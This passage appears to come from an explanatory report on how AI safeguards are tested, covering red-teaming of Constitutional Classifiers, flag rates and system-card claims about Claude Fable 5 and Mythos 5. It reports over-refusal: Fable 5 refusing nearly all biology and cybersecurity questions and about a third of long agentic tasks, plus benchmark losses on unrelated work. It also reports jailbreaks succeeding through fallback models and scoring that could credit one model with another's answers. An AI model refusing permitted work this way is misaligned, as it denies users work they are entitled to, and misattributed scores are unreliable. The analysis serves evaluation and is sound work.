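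Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that consistently drew detailed answers to all eight questions. An intermediate version had also withstood the paid bounty program, but experts outside the program broke it using automated tools and considerable effort. A test that relies only on bounty hunters can therefore miss attacks that an automated search would help find.

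The 0.05% figure is not strictly an over-refusal rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. It also covers all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with dangerous chemistry or biology. If 1% of exchanges concerned those subjects and received all the flags, the filter would be flagging 5% of them.

### What system cards report

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which requests it is tested with. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. But Fable 5 had safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly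 100% of questions in those two fields.

| What was tested | Refusal figure | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% flagged | Production traffic |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 35% refused | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nearly 100% refused | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions |

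The card's description and the outside results can both be accurate because they cover different requests. For a biologist choosing a model, the last row is more useful than the second row.

Scoring is also more complicated when Fable 5 hands requests to an older model. One evaluator included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published two scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch could happen in the middle of a task and only a separate log entry recorded it, so a tester who read only the replies could credit Fable 5 with the older model's work.

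Anthropic later loosened some of these safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The 85% cut does not show how many of the earlier blocks were mistakes, because a looser filter can also let more harmful requests through.

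In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more readily than Opus 5's. It acknowledges that they will still block some benign uses and says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These statements address both errors but don't include the rates a customer would need for the traffic calculation. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also lack an over-refusal rate.

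Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights but different safeguards, so training cannot explain a difference in their scores. Comparing them is therefore an unusually clean test of how much safeguards reduce performance. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks involved no cybersecurity.

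The safeguards can affect the other error too. paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards trigger. A test of Fable 5.1's weights alone would have missed those failures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. Testers with access to both models can therefore again measure harmful answers and lost work with and without the stronger safeguards.
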